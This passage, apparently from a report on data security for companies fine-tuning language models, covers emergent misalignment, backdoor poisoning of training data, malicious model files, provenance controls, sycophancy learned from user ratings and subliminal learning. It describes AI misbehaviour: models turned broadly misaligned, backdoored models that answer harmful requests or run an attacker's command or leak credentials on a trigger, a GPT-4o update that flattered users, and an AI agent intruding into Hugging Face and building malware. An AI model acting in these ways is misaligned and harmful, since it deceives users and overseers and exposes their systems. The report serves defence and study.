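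*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two control conditions, neither of which produced the effect. In the first, models were also trained on 6,000 examples, but of secure code, which rules out code training in general as the cause. In the second, models were trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate educational purpose. This result is more surprising, because it shows that flawed code isn't enough either. The context seems to matter. Hiding a flaw from someone who wanted working code is a small act of sabotage, and the model may learn the general pattern behind it. Later work cited by Reddy and colleagues supports this reading. One group found internal features resembling a "misaligned persona" that predict and control the behaviour, and another argues that general misalignment is a more stable solution for training to find than a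 narrow habit of writing bad code.

Insecure code isn't exactly harmless, but a company could easily train on it by accident. A firm that builds a coding assistant from its own repositories will include any vulnerabilities its programmers left in them. The risk would be much lower than in the experiment, since most of the firm's code would presumably be sound, but the experiment doesn't show what a small share of flawed code would do.

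Emergent misalignment also requires a different test, because a set of harmful requests only shows whether the model refuses them. To find out whether the model volunteers bad advice, a company has to ask it ordinary open-ended questions and read the answers.

### Ranking examples by the change they cause

If a few examples cause most of the damage, a company could remove them and train on the rest, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Reddy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 100 carefully chosen harmless examples raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. But Guo and colleagues got 76% from random examples, and still got 53% from the 100 examples that the same ranking method rated least dangerous. *DataShield* (2026), however, reports that models became slightly safer after training on the 1,000 examples its own method ranked safest. The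 choice of data clearly affects how much safety is lost, but whether it can prevent the loss probably depends on the model and how hard the company trains it.

Any such ranking needs a way to find dangerous examples that look harmless. Reddy and colleagues ignore what an example looks like and calculate how training on it would change the model. This change is the gradient, a long list of numbers with one entry for each weight. They also calculate the gradients for a set of known harmful answers and compare the two. In simplified form,

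score(z) = average over t of g(z) · g(t),

where z is a training example, t is a harmful answer, and g is the gradient that each produces. A high score means that learning from z would push the weights in much the same direction as learning to give harmful answers.

Full gradients for a large dataset would take up far too much space, so Reddy and colleagues use only the last four blocks of the network and compress the result for each layer to 64 numbers. With a small model, the calculation took about an hour for 939,343 examples on eight high-end graphics processors. A company with a few thousand records could presumably run it easily.

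#### What an AUC of 0.865 means

They first tried the method on emergent misalignment. They took two models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, collected harmful answers from each, and scored the original 12,000 code examples against those answers. Insecure code should score higher than secure code.

The usual summary of such a test is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn insecure example scores higher than a randomly drawn secure one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

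The share of insecure examples the method finds depends on how many secure ones the company is willing to lose, so an AUC of 0.865 does not mean that it finds 86.5% of them. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width (an assumption, for illustration), a cut-off that discards one secure example in five would catch about three quarters of the insecure ones in the Mistral case and about a third in the Qwen case. A cut-off that discards only 1% of the secure examples would catch about 22% of the insecure ones in the Mistral case.

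Both figures also come from models that were already misaligned, scored against their own harmful answers. They are therefore stronger evidence that damage can be traced to its source afterwards than that a company could have spotted the dangerous examples beforehand. Scores from one model did not always carry over to another.

#### Filtering a real dataset

Filtering before training is the more useful application, and Reddy and colleagues tested it separately. They took Tulu 3, a popular public training set, and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to those of known unsafe answers. They then trained four models on the remainder and attacked them with an automated method that searches for text to defeat refusals. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full dataset, on a random 80%, and on the 80% that a language model judged safest from reading the content:

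| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by content | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

For the three small models, filtering by content barely lowered attack success. Filtering by gradient lowered it by 7 to 11 points, with little effect on most tests of ability. The headline 22% reduction is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0% in one model. In the largest model, removing examples at random produced nearly half of the improvement.

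The filter makes mistakes that a human reviewer would find odd. It removed 39% of a subset that includes plain refusals of harmful requests, which are presumably among the examples a company most wants to keep. It also removed an exchange in which a user types "hi" and the model offers to help.

Some patterns in the removed data make sense. Simple requests for short pieces of code and arithmetic word problems were more likely to be removed than problems that needed a long derivation. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, though they stress that they haven't established this. If true, it would be awkward for companies, because most of them want short, direct answers from a support assistant.

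### What this adds to a threat model

A threat model that lists only malicious people does not cover this kind of accident. Neither the staff who collected the booking-support messages nor the customers who wrote them had bad intentions, so there was nobody to deter. A provenance record would have shown that every message came from a trusted source, and a content filter would have found nothing to flag.

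The threat model entry should therefore describe an event instead of a person: any training run, on any data, may weaken safety behaviour. The organisation is the actor. It has full control of the data and often of the settings, and a weakened model can affect everyone it serves. A single run seems unlikely to do serious damage if it trains adapters with mild settings on specialist data, but much more likely to if it changes all the weights. Published results vary too much to estimate either probability.

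A company can reduce the risk by using an adapter, keeping the update steps small and removing personal data. It can't tell from these choices whether a particular model is still safe, so it also has to test each tuned model before release, in the languages and thinking mode its customers will use. Stanford HAI recommended in 2024 that providers tell their customers that the base model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. Customers who aren't told this could reasonably assume that the provider's safety results still apply.

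Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that an attacker could deliberately look for entirely harmless data that does unusual damage to safety. The ranking methods above could help the attacker find it. A company that received such a dataset from a supplier could not tell from the content whether the examples had been chosen to weaken safety.

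## Poisoned records in datasets from outside suppliers

Poisoned records can get into a bought dataset even when the supplier is honest. A contractor who writes examples for the supplier may plant them, or someone may tamper with a clean dataset on a public server. Either way, the buyer has a few bad records among thousands or millions of ordinary ones. If the bad records are meant to create a backdoor, adding more ordinary data does not seem to weaken their effect much.

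Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the pretraining data of each. The poison was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked with 250 documents at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, but at no size with 100. The largest models were trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

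### Backdoors planted during fine-tuning

The paper's separate fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case of an outside data supplier, because a company that adapts somebody else's model doesn't pretrain it. In these experiments, Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor more harmful than gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests as usual but to answer them when a trigger followed. For every poisoned record, the dataset held one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless.

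Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference to the number of poisoned records the attack needed. The researchers fitted a curve to their results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β.

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned records. As β grows, k quickly approaches zero, and n^(−k) then approaches 1 whatever the size of n. By this curve, an attack success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned records in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, and the attacker needs three more records. (The curve describes one model under one set of training conditions, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could give a different equation, so neither number is a safe limit.)

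A backdoor that switched the model's answers to German gave a similar result in GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned records were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. The size of the update steps mattered more than dataset size, with 20 poisoned records enough at the largest steps tested and 90 needed at the smallest. A company that keeps its update steps small to preserve the model's refusals, as the previous section suggested, therefore also makes a backdoor somewhat harder to plant.

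Other experiments give numbers of the same order. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used 24,500 training examples, including 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90% when the trigger was present and near zero when it was absent. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples were enough to make models insert a chosen kind of detail, such as a particular place or year, into their answers to one type of task. Average success across twelve models ranged from 21% to 58%, depending on how the examples were written, and the poisoning had almost no effect on other tasks.

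### Why the count can matter more than the share

Suppose a supplier plants 250 records with a trigger in a small dataset and in a large one, and the buyer trains on each dataset once in batches of 32:

| | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Updates to the weights | about 313 | 31,250 |
| Poisoned records the model learns from | 250 | 250 |
| Average distance between poisoned records | 40 records | 4,000 records |
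| Chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one | almost 100% | 22% |

In both cases the model trains on 250 examples that link the trigger to the planted behaviour. The clean records don't contain the trigger, so they don't show the model how to respond to it. Training on invoices and password resets changes the weights in many ways, but few of those changes specifically undo the link.

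Unlike a poisoned record with a trigger, one without a trigger trains the model towards answering harmful requests in general, so every ordinary refusal in the data counteracts its effect.

The last row of the table shows a problem for buyers, because a larger dataset barely raises the number of poisoned records an attacker needs but makes them much harder to find by spot checks. A reviewer who reads 1,000 records from the large dataset will usually see no poisoned ones.

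The count isn't decisive for every kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted data worsened a model's general command of language. The damage followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where Δ is the loss of quality, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants for a given model and amount of training. More clean data does dilute this kind of damage. Share also seems to matter in preference training. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to plant a backdoor that worked on all requests.

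### What the 250 documents do not show

The pretraining experiment only made models produce gibberish, which is annoying but not very harmful, so it doesn't show that 250 web pages can make any chatbot dangerous. Anthropic, which collaborated on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder targets such as bypassing safety guardrails.

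Souly and colleagues also didn't show that a pretraining backdoor survives realistic safety training. In a small simulation with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training that directly contradicted the planted behaviour reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. Their fine-tuning backdoors also faded when all the poisoned records came first, with the attack success rate close to zero after about 100,000 clean records. A company that mixes bought and trusted data could therefore gain some protection by training on the trusted data last, though it would be unwise to rely on this alone.

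*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later filled part of the gap. The researchers planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then gave each model complete, clean post-training. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model (4 billion weights) ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger occurred naturally in the user's own files. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker has to place in front of the agent, the figure was 10.5%.

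With only 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, compared with 0% without the trigger, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 tries worked. This was a single training run. Souly and colleagues used a tenth as many documents to plant gibberish output, but here the planted behaviour was more complex and had to survive post-training, and the attack barely worked. The number of records an attacker needs may stay nearly constant as the dataset grows and still vary enormously between planted behaviours.

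The effect of model size is also unsettled. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but less of the planted preference for one name over another in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). In the latter, a model with 65 million weights retained about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, while models with around a billion retained under 15%. Those models are tiny by current standards and the two studies planted different behaviours, so neither result is strong evidence about frontier models.

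These doubts about pretraining offer limited reassurance to a company that buys fine-tuning data. The company trains the model on any poisoned records after the developer's safety training, so only the company's own later training could remove a backdoor.

### A few records with a trigger, or control of the whole job

Microsoft's one-prompt experiment and the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues both ended with models that answered harmful requests. They describe very different attackers.

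| | Microsoft's experiment | Fine-tuning by Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The prompt, the grader, the training code and the weights | A few dozen records |
| Share of the training | All of it | Below 0.1% in the largest datasets |
| When the model complies | With no trigger needed | When the trigger is present |
| What an ordinary safety test finds | A large rise in harmful answers | Little or nothing |

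A supplier needs more records than Microsoft did but far less access. The supplier's attack also has a narrower effect, which changes who is at risk. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the main danger is that the attacker, or anyone the attacker tells, will use the company's assistant to get answers to harmful requests at the company's expense.

The company's customers are in more danger if the trigger turns up in their own work, as the file names did in Hu and colleagues' experiment, or if an attacker can put it in a document the model reads. How many people an attack can affect therefore depends on the trigger as well as on how many people use the model.

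### Why a backdoor passes ordinary safety tests

Souly and colleagues trained one Llama model on 1,000 records, 100 of them poisoned. The model refused every harmful request without the trigger but answered 96% of those with it. A release gate that used a standard set of harmful requests, without the trigger, would have measured an attack success rate of zero.

Trying random phrases won't help much. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. Phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off a backdoor, about 7% of the time in this model, but a tester would first have to guess one. Some triggers are ordinary facts about the situation, such as the date, so a filter for strange strings would miss them.

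A model's general ability doesn't show whether it has been poisoned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size), and they never ran the attacker's command in response to ordinary requests from a standard command-line test.

Even a test that happens to include the trigger can miss the harm if the tester looks only at the answers. *SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates an agent that gives the same visible answer with and without the trigger, but also sends the user's credentials elsewhere when the trigger is present. A release gate for agents therefore has to record every action an agent takes as well as its text.

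Some scanners look for traces of a backdoor in the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is encouraging, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Scanning also requires access to the model's weights, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

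### Adapters and models from public repositories

An adapter's publisher chooses all of its training data and runs the training, and so has nearly as much control as Microsoft's researchers had and far more than a seller of records. Filtering data at intake is no defence because the adapter arrives without its training data.

Laboratory demonstrations show that small adapters can carry backdoors. Clarke and colleagues planted one in adapters of every size they tried, including the smallest their method allows. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists adapters, poisoned data and fully retrained weights among the established places to hide a backdoor.

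The real incidents of 2026 mostly involved malicious software in or alongside model files, which attacks the computer that opens them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Despite the title, a download does not necessarily mean a victim. In the main campaign, the attacker published model files with a hidden program inside and later changed the files so that the model would print the command to unpack it.

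Also in November, a new account published a supposedly tuned version of a small Llama model that was really a program for stealing credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built the program, and the first passwords it stole were the agent's own. Hugging Face disabled all thirteen repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim. A month earlier, Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026) reported a wave of counterfeit copies of the Qwen2 model that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, including a popular one that contained no model.

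An autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face in July and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Mitchell (2026), in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*, reports that the attacker got in through a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing system. The attack worked through the software that processed the dataset and did not require training a model on it.

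There seems to be no confirmed public case from 2025 or 2026 in which poisoned training records put a backdoor into a company's deployed model. This is only limited reassurance, because attackers have good reason to keep a working backdoor secret and victims see few signs of it. Still, companies should probably address malicious files first, because those attacks are already happening.

### Provenance controls, step by step

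Suppose a software firm trains its support assistant on 100,000 records and buys 20,000 of them from a new supplier. Access controls and encryption protect the records from outsiders, but as Sherman (2025) points out in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, they don't stop poisoning. Records that were poisoned before encryption are still poisoned after the firm decrypts them. The firm needs controls that establish where the records came from and limit their effect on the model.

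#### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If a single character changes, the hash is completely different. The supplier publishes the hash, and the firm recomputes it on delivery and again just before training. A match shows that the file has not changed since the supplier hashed it.

Hashes are particularly useful for datasets that consist of web addresses, because the content at an address can change after the makers check it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could exploit this to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for around $60. That is about 40,000 images. If the makers had recorded a hash of each image, a buyer could discard any image that no longer matched its hash.

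A firm that pinned the hash of a model file it had tested would also have avoided the later, armed version in Düzgün's main campaign, but the hash would not have revealed the program already hidden in the first version. The firm also has to get the hash from somewhere the attacker can't edit, since anyone who can replace a file on a server can often replace the hash stored next to it.

#### Signatures

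A digital signature solves that last problem by tying the hash to an identity. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released free tools that sign and verify models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The foundation has since published a standard signature format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. *From Model to Trust*, a 2025 SciPy conference talk, extended the same approach to datasets.

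The tools can also record each signing event in a public log that anyone can check, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. If a thief signs something with a supplier's identity, the supplier may notice an entry it didn't make.

A valid signature shows who supplied a record and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that the record is harmless. A supplier can sign a poisoned dataset knowingly, or without knowing that a contractor poisoned it.

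The firm also has to check who signed the model. A counterfeiter can put its own valid signature on a fake Qwen2, so the firm should accept only signatures made with the key it expects from the real publisher. Google (2023), an early supporter of model signing, acknowledged that a signature "cannot answer every question" users have about a model, and proposed adding a record of how the model was built.

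#### Lineage records

A lineage record lists what went into each dataset and model. For every data record, the firm would store the supplier, the delivery date, the hash and any changes made by the firm's staff or scripts. For every trained model, it would store the hashes of the base model and all datasets, the version of the training code and the settings. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the standards group C2PA, describes tamper-evident credentials for training datasets and models.

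A complete lineage record shows which models were trained on data from which source. If the firm discovers in March that a supplier was dishonest, it can find every model trained on that supplier's data since January and withdraw it. The record can't show which suppliers are dishonest, and any vague entry weakens it, since a label such as "various public sources" is nearly useless for tracing data to a supplier.

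#### Quarantine

The firm can quarantine and examine a new source before using it. It should first open the files on an isolated machine, given how the Hugging Face intrusion began. It can then screen the content. The records that overcame refusals in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained openly harmful answers, which do not belong in a set of support conversations, and a good filter would catch most of them.

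Whether the attack works depends on how many poisoned records get past the filter. A filter that catches 90% of them would leave nine if the attacker plants 90, which is probably too few for the attack to work, but 100 if the attacker plants 1,000, which is probably enough.

Training a trial model on the new source alone and testing it can miss a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 5,000 lists of numbers that came from a copy of the same model with instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them mentioned the name Michael. The tuned model never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists from requests without that name strengthened the backdoor, and the model then answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

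Their explanation is that the poisoned records always contain the task and the trigger together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the planted behaviour. Clean records contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. They express this in a simple formula for the share L of the behaviour that the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

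The number of poisoned records is n_p, the number of clean records is n_c, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean records of the same kind raises L to about 0.76.

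The effect has limits. It appeared in small models, and with enough poisoned records one of them learned the behaviour without any clean data. In a test more directly related to safety, the share of misaligned answers with the trigger present rose only from 6.7% to 15.7%.

It is still a good reason to change the trial. The firm should train one model on its real mixture with the new source and another without it, then compare the two. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's template or tag, before mixing the data. They haven't tested this, but it takes little work and would remove the trigger for some backdoors.

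#### Caps on each source

A cap limits how many records any one source can contribute. Firms tend to think of caps as percentages, but the evidence on backdoors suggests that percentage caps allow far too many records. In a dataset of 100,000 records, a 1% cap allows 1,000 from each source, more than ten times what the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor needed. The firm would need more than 2,000 sources to keep each one below 50 records.

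That is impractical for bought datasets, but it can work for public contributions from many individuals. The cap limits how much any one contributor could have poisoned, provided that the accounts belong to different people. For a bulk supplier, a cap does more to limit general loss of quality than to prevent a backdoor.

#### Retraining without a source

If the firm comes to distrust the supplier, it can retrain the assistant without the supplier's 20,000 records, provided it has kept the other data, the training settings and the original base model. It has to start from that base model because the suspect model could carry the backdoor over. Firms can usually afford to repeat fine-tuning but rarely pretraining, which is why the provenance of the base model matters so much.

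Retraining is the only one of these controls that removes the source's influence without anyone knowing the trigger. It is less conclusive for identifying which source was poisoned. If a known backdoor disappears when the firm leaves out one source, that source was necessary for the backdoor, but Clarke and colleagues' results mean it wasn't necessarily the poisoned one. Leaving out the clean lists would have removed the German answers too. Before accusing a supplier, the firm should look for records from that source that contain the trigger.

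## User feedback and model outputs that return as training data

A company that trains only on data from its own product has no outside supplier, but the data still comes from its users and its models. In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated the product's GPT-4o model after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic, although no attacker was involved. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

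### What the ratings did to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement training, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

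Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings have weight w, then

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × ratings.

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as w, the weight given to what users like, is below 25%. Two changes that each added 15 percentage points to w would be harmless separately, but together they would raise it above 25% and train the model to flatter.

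OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company chose to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

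The live comparison was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such comparisons partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal it had just used to reward the model in training. That training should raise the model's ratings whether or not it makes the model more useful. A release gate therefore needs at least one measure that the training did not reward.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to a collection of reactions titled *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. Dropping ratings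 altogether would discard useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means that something did go wrong. But once ratings feed into the reward, users help grade the model, so the company needs to check what they reward.

### Whether one user can change the model for everyone

The people who rated GPT-4o were presumably honest, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies what a dishonest rater could do. The attacker has an ordinary account and can write prompts and rate answers, but cannot edit answers or access the training system. This means the attacker can only reinforce things the model already says, but can choose prompts that make it give the wanted answer some of the time, then rate that answer up and the correct one down.

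In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest were ordinary feedback. The model was Zephyr-7B, a small open model, trained with a method that learns from separate good and bad ratings instead of paired comparisons.

| Planted behaviour | Type of test | Planted answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Choice of two answers | 51–65% |
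| False financial news | Choice of two answers | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Choice of two answers | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the invented animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed after training.

The attack was less effective at planting false facts when the model was tested with open-ended questions, where it went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was probably easier to plant because the model could already write it, and training only had to make it more likely to do so.

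The evidence on dilution is also mixed. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, which fits the previous section's finding that the number of poisoned records can matter more than their share. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add examples may need a large number of them to mislead preference training. The open-ended results fit that proof better. Hillel and colleagues also repeated the attack with DPO and describe the effects as comparable, but the figures they report are much lower, at 11% on the choice of two answers and 5% on open-ended questions.

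The simulated pipeline favoured the attacker because it used artificial logs in which every poisoned rating reached the training set and one person supplied a tenth of all the feedback. A product with millions of users would rarely be so exposed, although a firm with a few hundred active customers could be. The experiment didn't test whether ratings can remove refusals, so it is evidence about planted facts and bad coding habits, not about safety behaviour in general.

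Attackers have tried to corrupt feedback in real products. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports at least four large attempts over one winter to mistrain Gmail's spam filter by marking huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users, made antisemitic statements within a day of its release in 2016. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack, according to the textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*.

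### How a habit spread through reused answers

A model's own answers can also return as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example through several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its uses of the word, so "goblin" was about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in others.

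The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it scored answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy setting was on, but goblins also became more common with the setting off, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then found many goblins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. The company describes a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model produces more of it, and some of those answers become examples for further training.

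OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so it still had the habit, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress it. A slightly greater tendency to comply with bad requests could spread in the same way, and would be much harder to notice than goblins, which are easy to search for.

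### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Searching the text may not work at all for what researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that one model can pick up another's preferences from data that never mentions them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment, which has four steps:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
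2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on the numbers, 10,000 examples in this case, without seeing the instruction about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and 100 answers to each.

The student often names the teacher's animal. In one test by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. In a small Qwen model, they found it for only four animals.

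*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the transfer works when teacher and student share a base model. This suggests that the numbers reflect small quirks in that particular network, rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode. Training a near-identical network to reproduce the quirks also reproduces part of their cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to one direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing the teacher in that direction while it generated the data made the student name cats about twenty times as often, and removing the direction from the data prevented the transfer.

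#### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, for two reasons. The size of the adapter matters. LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices, B and A, to the original weights W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here the rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change can use, and α scales the change. For wolves, the effect peaked at rank 32, shrank at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1.

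The other condition is the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before every conversation. The table shows the strongest result for wolves at any rank:

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 50.4% |
| Qwen's default | None | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Qwen's default | 1.0% |

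These limits are less reassuring for a company that trains on its own logs. Such a company usually trains adapters and often uses the same system prompt in training and in service. The model that produced the logs and the model trained on them necessarily share a base model. The company could therefore meet all the conditions for the effect unintentionally, and it would miss the effect if it tested the tuned model without the usual system prompt.

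*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) later found the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks, although it varied a lot within a task. In text summaries, for example, a preference for whales transferred almost every time and one for giraffes never did. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that learned skills and backdoors can also transfer. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a related trait sometimes transfers more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss the change.

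How much subliminal learning matters in practice is uncertain. Most of the experiments use a teacher with one strong, artificial preference, and real training data is larger and more varied, as *Beyond Owls* acknowledges. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports that a method tested on its new tasks detects and prevents the transfer of traits without harming the model's performance, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to read the acquired trait directly from the adapter. For now, a company should test the model that writes its training data, because filtering the text does not reliably remove that model's faults.

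### Products that retrain on live use

The coding tool Cursor shows how fast these loops can run. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept, and trains on the result, all within about two hours. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

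0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should stay silent unless p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The rewards are based on signals such as whether the code stays in the project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. In a live comparison, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

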